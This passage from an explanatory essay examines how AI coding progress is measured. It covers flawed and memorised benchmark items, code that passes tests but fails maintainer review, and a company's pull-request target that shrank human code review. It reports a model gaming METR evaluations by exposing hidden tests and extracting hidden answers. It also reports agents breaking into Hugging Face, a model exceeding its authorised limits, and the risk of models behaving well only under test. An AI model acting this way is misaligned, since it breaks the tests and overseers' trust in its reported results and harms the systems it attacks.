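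The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the problems were at fault, OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 problems that one of its older models had often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. About a third of the 138 had tests that required details a correct repair didn't need. One test, for example, required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the problem description. Nearly a fifth had tests for features that the description left out.

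The answers were also public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes, sometimes word for word. Developers may not have intended this, since they train models on large amounts of public code. OpenAI concluded in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting the scores.

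About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a programmer who solved all the others and none of these would score roughly 84 per cent. The leading models were already close to that. A much higher score would have been better evidence of memorisation, or of lucky guesses about unstated requirements, than of skill.

OpenAI also had a possible commercial motive. Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history, according to *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. But the research institute Epoch AI, which doesn't sell a competing model, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

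OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30 per cent of its problems were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken problems, because it failed only about 20 per cent of all the problems. Some broken problems had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. In other cases the model presumably guessed an unstated requirement or had seen it before.

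OpenAI's audits are the kind of repair that Christiano expected to work only for a while. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months as the company's preferred coding test and its successor lasted less than a year, though two benchmarks can't establish a trend. AI agents, which are models that can run programs and take many steps without help, sped up the second audit by investigating suspicious problems before a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken problems, but engineers who reviewed the same suspicious problems found 249, so OpenAI would have missed some faults if it had relied on the agents alone.

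### Code that passes and code that people accept

Even a good test covers only part of what programmers want. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the original programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR staff read 15 of its attempts and judged that none was ready to use, including the four that passed. Those four would have needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, and three had poor documentation. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers weren't the people who run the projects.

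METR's 2026 study corrected both weaknesses. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified and 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know which solutions came from AI. They approved only 68 per cent of the human solutions. After allowing for this inconsistency, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again.

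The agents couldn't see the tests, so most of the rejected code didn't come from cheating. It is closer to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts for a worker who has two tasks and gets a bonus for only one. If training rewards code that passes tests, it does little to encourage code that other people can easily read and maintain.

The study also tests Christiano's prediction fairly directly, because it covered five models released between 2024 and 2025. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' approval, so the gap seemed to be widening. But the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the gap seemed to narrow. METR calls the evidence for a widening gap weak, and it is compatible with a gap that stays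 the same.

The newer models had also improved at things the tests did not measure. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in the quality of its code, whereas the code from OpenAI's GPT-5 was much weaker in quality than that from Anthropic's models. Developers evidently have some choice about how good a model is at things the tests leave out, and customers who read the code can tell the difference.

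### Agents that cheat

An AI system is reward hacking when it scores well on a task's measure without doing the task as intended. This is a form of gaming, but the system doesn't have to understand that it is doing anything wrong. If training gives the same reward to a real solution and to a trick that the marking software wrongly accepts, it will reinforce both, and the trick may be easier to find.

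In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

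| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR (2026) considers none of these figures reliable. It normally counts cheating as failure, which puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. A tester who looked only at the final scores would have reported a time horizon more than 20 times as long. The model that cheated most would then have had an advantage among buyers who relied on that tester, like the charity that gamed its metrics in the earlier example.

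Reward hacking can also cause harm outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how a test scored them.

METR nevertheless found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would worry more if a later model appeared much better behaved, because it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had the right to approve METR's report before publication. METR says they did not make it change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat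 the evaluation as formal oversight.

The monitoring depends partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models on whether this reasoning looks acceptable, since such training could teach them to cheat without writing about it. This supports Ngo's distinction between measures for training and measures for checking. But a developer under pressure to reduce cheating would be tempted to train against every sign of it, and the reported rate would then fall whether or not the cheating stopped.

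### A company that doubled its count of code

Companies that buy AI tools have to decide how to measure the benefits. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months. He measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it adds the change to the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records on 802 developers.

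The average developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109 per cent. Not all of this was due to AI. By comparing developers with their own earlier work and with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI had raised output by 46 per cent. Two methods with stricter comparison groups gave average increases of 14 and 18 per cent after a developer started using AI, and neither was clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

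They also looked for signs that developers had gamed the target. Output rose when each developer began using AI, but hardly at all on the date of the announcement. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

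These checks are good at detecting when people game the count by hand, but less good at detecting gaming with AI. Developers could meet the target with changes nobody needed much more easily once they had a tool to write them, so the timing would look the same as if the changes were useful. The tool can also make each change longer with almost no effort from the developer. He and colleagues accept that their checks don't measure how much the added code accomplishes.

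The clearest harm was to code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it becomes part of the program. The target rewarded developers for merging code but not for reviewing other people's. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The next table applies the reported percentages to a period that began with 100 pull requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
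|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers were commenting on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed had grown ninefold. AI tools reviewed 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, up from 19 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a fault, and the data do not cover slower problems, such as a program that nobody on staff understands any more.

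*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found the same pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, with less human review where there were more signs of automation. People had reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the typical rate for AI-written changes was 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor instead of by change, so a few very active people may account for it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

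Records can understate how much attention people give to agents' code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of agents' pull requests in popular projects, but warns that maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment. A count of merged changes can also credit AI with human work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that projects accepted most pull requests from Anthropic's Claude Code, but that a person had revised nearly half of the accepted ones first. A rejection doesn't always mean that the agent failed, either. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found a clear failure by the agent in only 36 per cent of rejected changes, while a third had no visible reason for rejection.

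The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads had not risen correspondingly. At the 180 per cent figure, developers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release than before.

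The gain shrank as the measure got closer to what users want. A company that counted only code would greatly overestimate the benefit. But the smaller figures may understate it. A release can contain more improvements than it used to, and people have limited time to try new programs, so downloads might stay flat even if the software got better. Review and testing may also be holding up useful code that will eventually reach users.

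A software company has good reasons to find out which explanation is right. The company He and colleagues studied was spending $856 per developer each month on Claude Code by April 2026, up from $42 nine months earlier. A manager can report the doubled count to the board for a year or two, but eventually somebody will ask whether the company is selling more software.

### Holding back a release

An AI developer can count its sales and benchmark scores within days of a release, but it can't count the accidents that a delay prevented. Anthropic, which had presented itself as unusually cautious, had protected safety from this disadvantage by pledging to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it weakened the pledge so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions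 to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). This is close to Christiano's claim that those who hold back fall behind.

Seven months later, however, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Competition had not eased, so something else must explain the decision.

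In 2026 OpenAI had a definite test result before the release, so the people who wanted to delay could point to a model exceeding its authority. With the flattering GPT-4o, the company's testers had only an impression to go on. Safety was still hard to measure, but one part of it had become measurable, much as Google's researchers made the long-term harm from extra advertisements measurable.

This kind of harm had also already happened. The break-in at Hugging Face had taken place only two months earlier, and according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), outside investigators had found that it was much larger than people first believed. A second incident with a model that had failed its own safety tests would have been very hard to defend to customers, courts or Congress. Outsiders had confirmed the harm, a check that Wells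 Fargo's managers escaped for 14 years.

Delay probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company that was behind. AFP reported in September that OpenAI had begun releasing its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of that month, so it still had a new product to sell. The case fits Ngo's argument about slack, but it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had withheld its only competitive model, or had kept the new one back after a rival overtook it.

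The two decisions also differ because Anthropic changed a promise about what it would do in future, while OpenAI postponed one product without promising to stop developing its successors. A company could refuse in advance to give up its position to competitors and still withhold a model that fails a serious test.

The protection such tests provide will depend on what OpenAI does after a model fails. It could find out why the model exceeded its limits, or it could keep retraining until the model passed. Retraining might produce a model that respects its limits, but it might also produce one that behaves well only when it recognises the test. The second outcome is plausible because METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about its test environment. OpenAI could reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of training and letting outsiders with access to its internal systems choose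 them.
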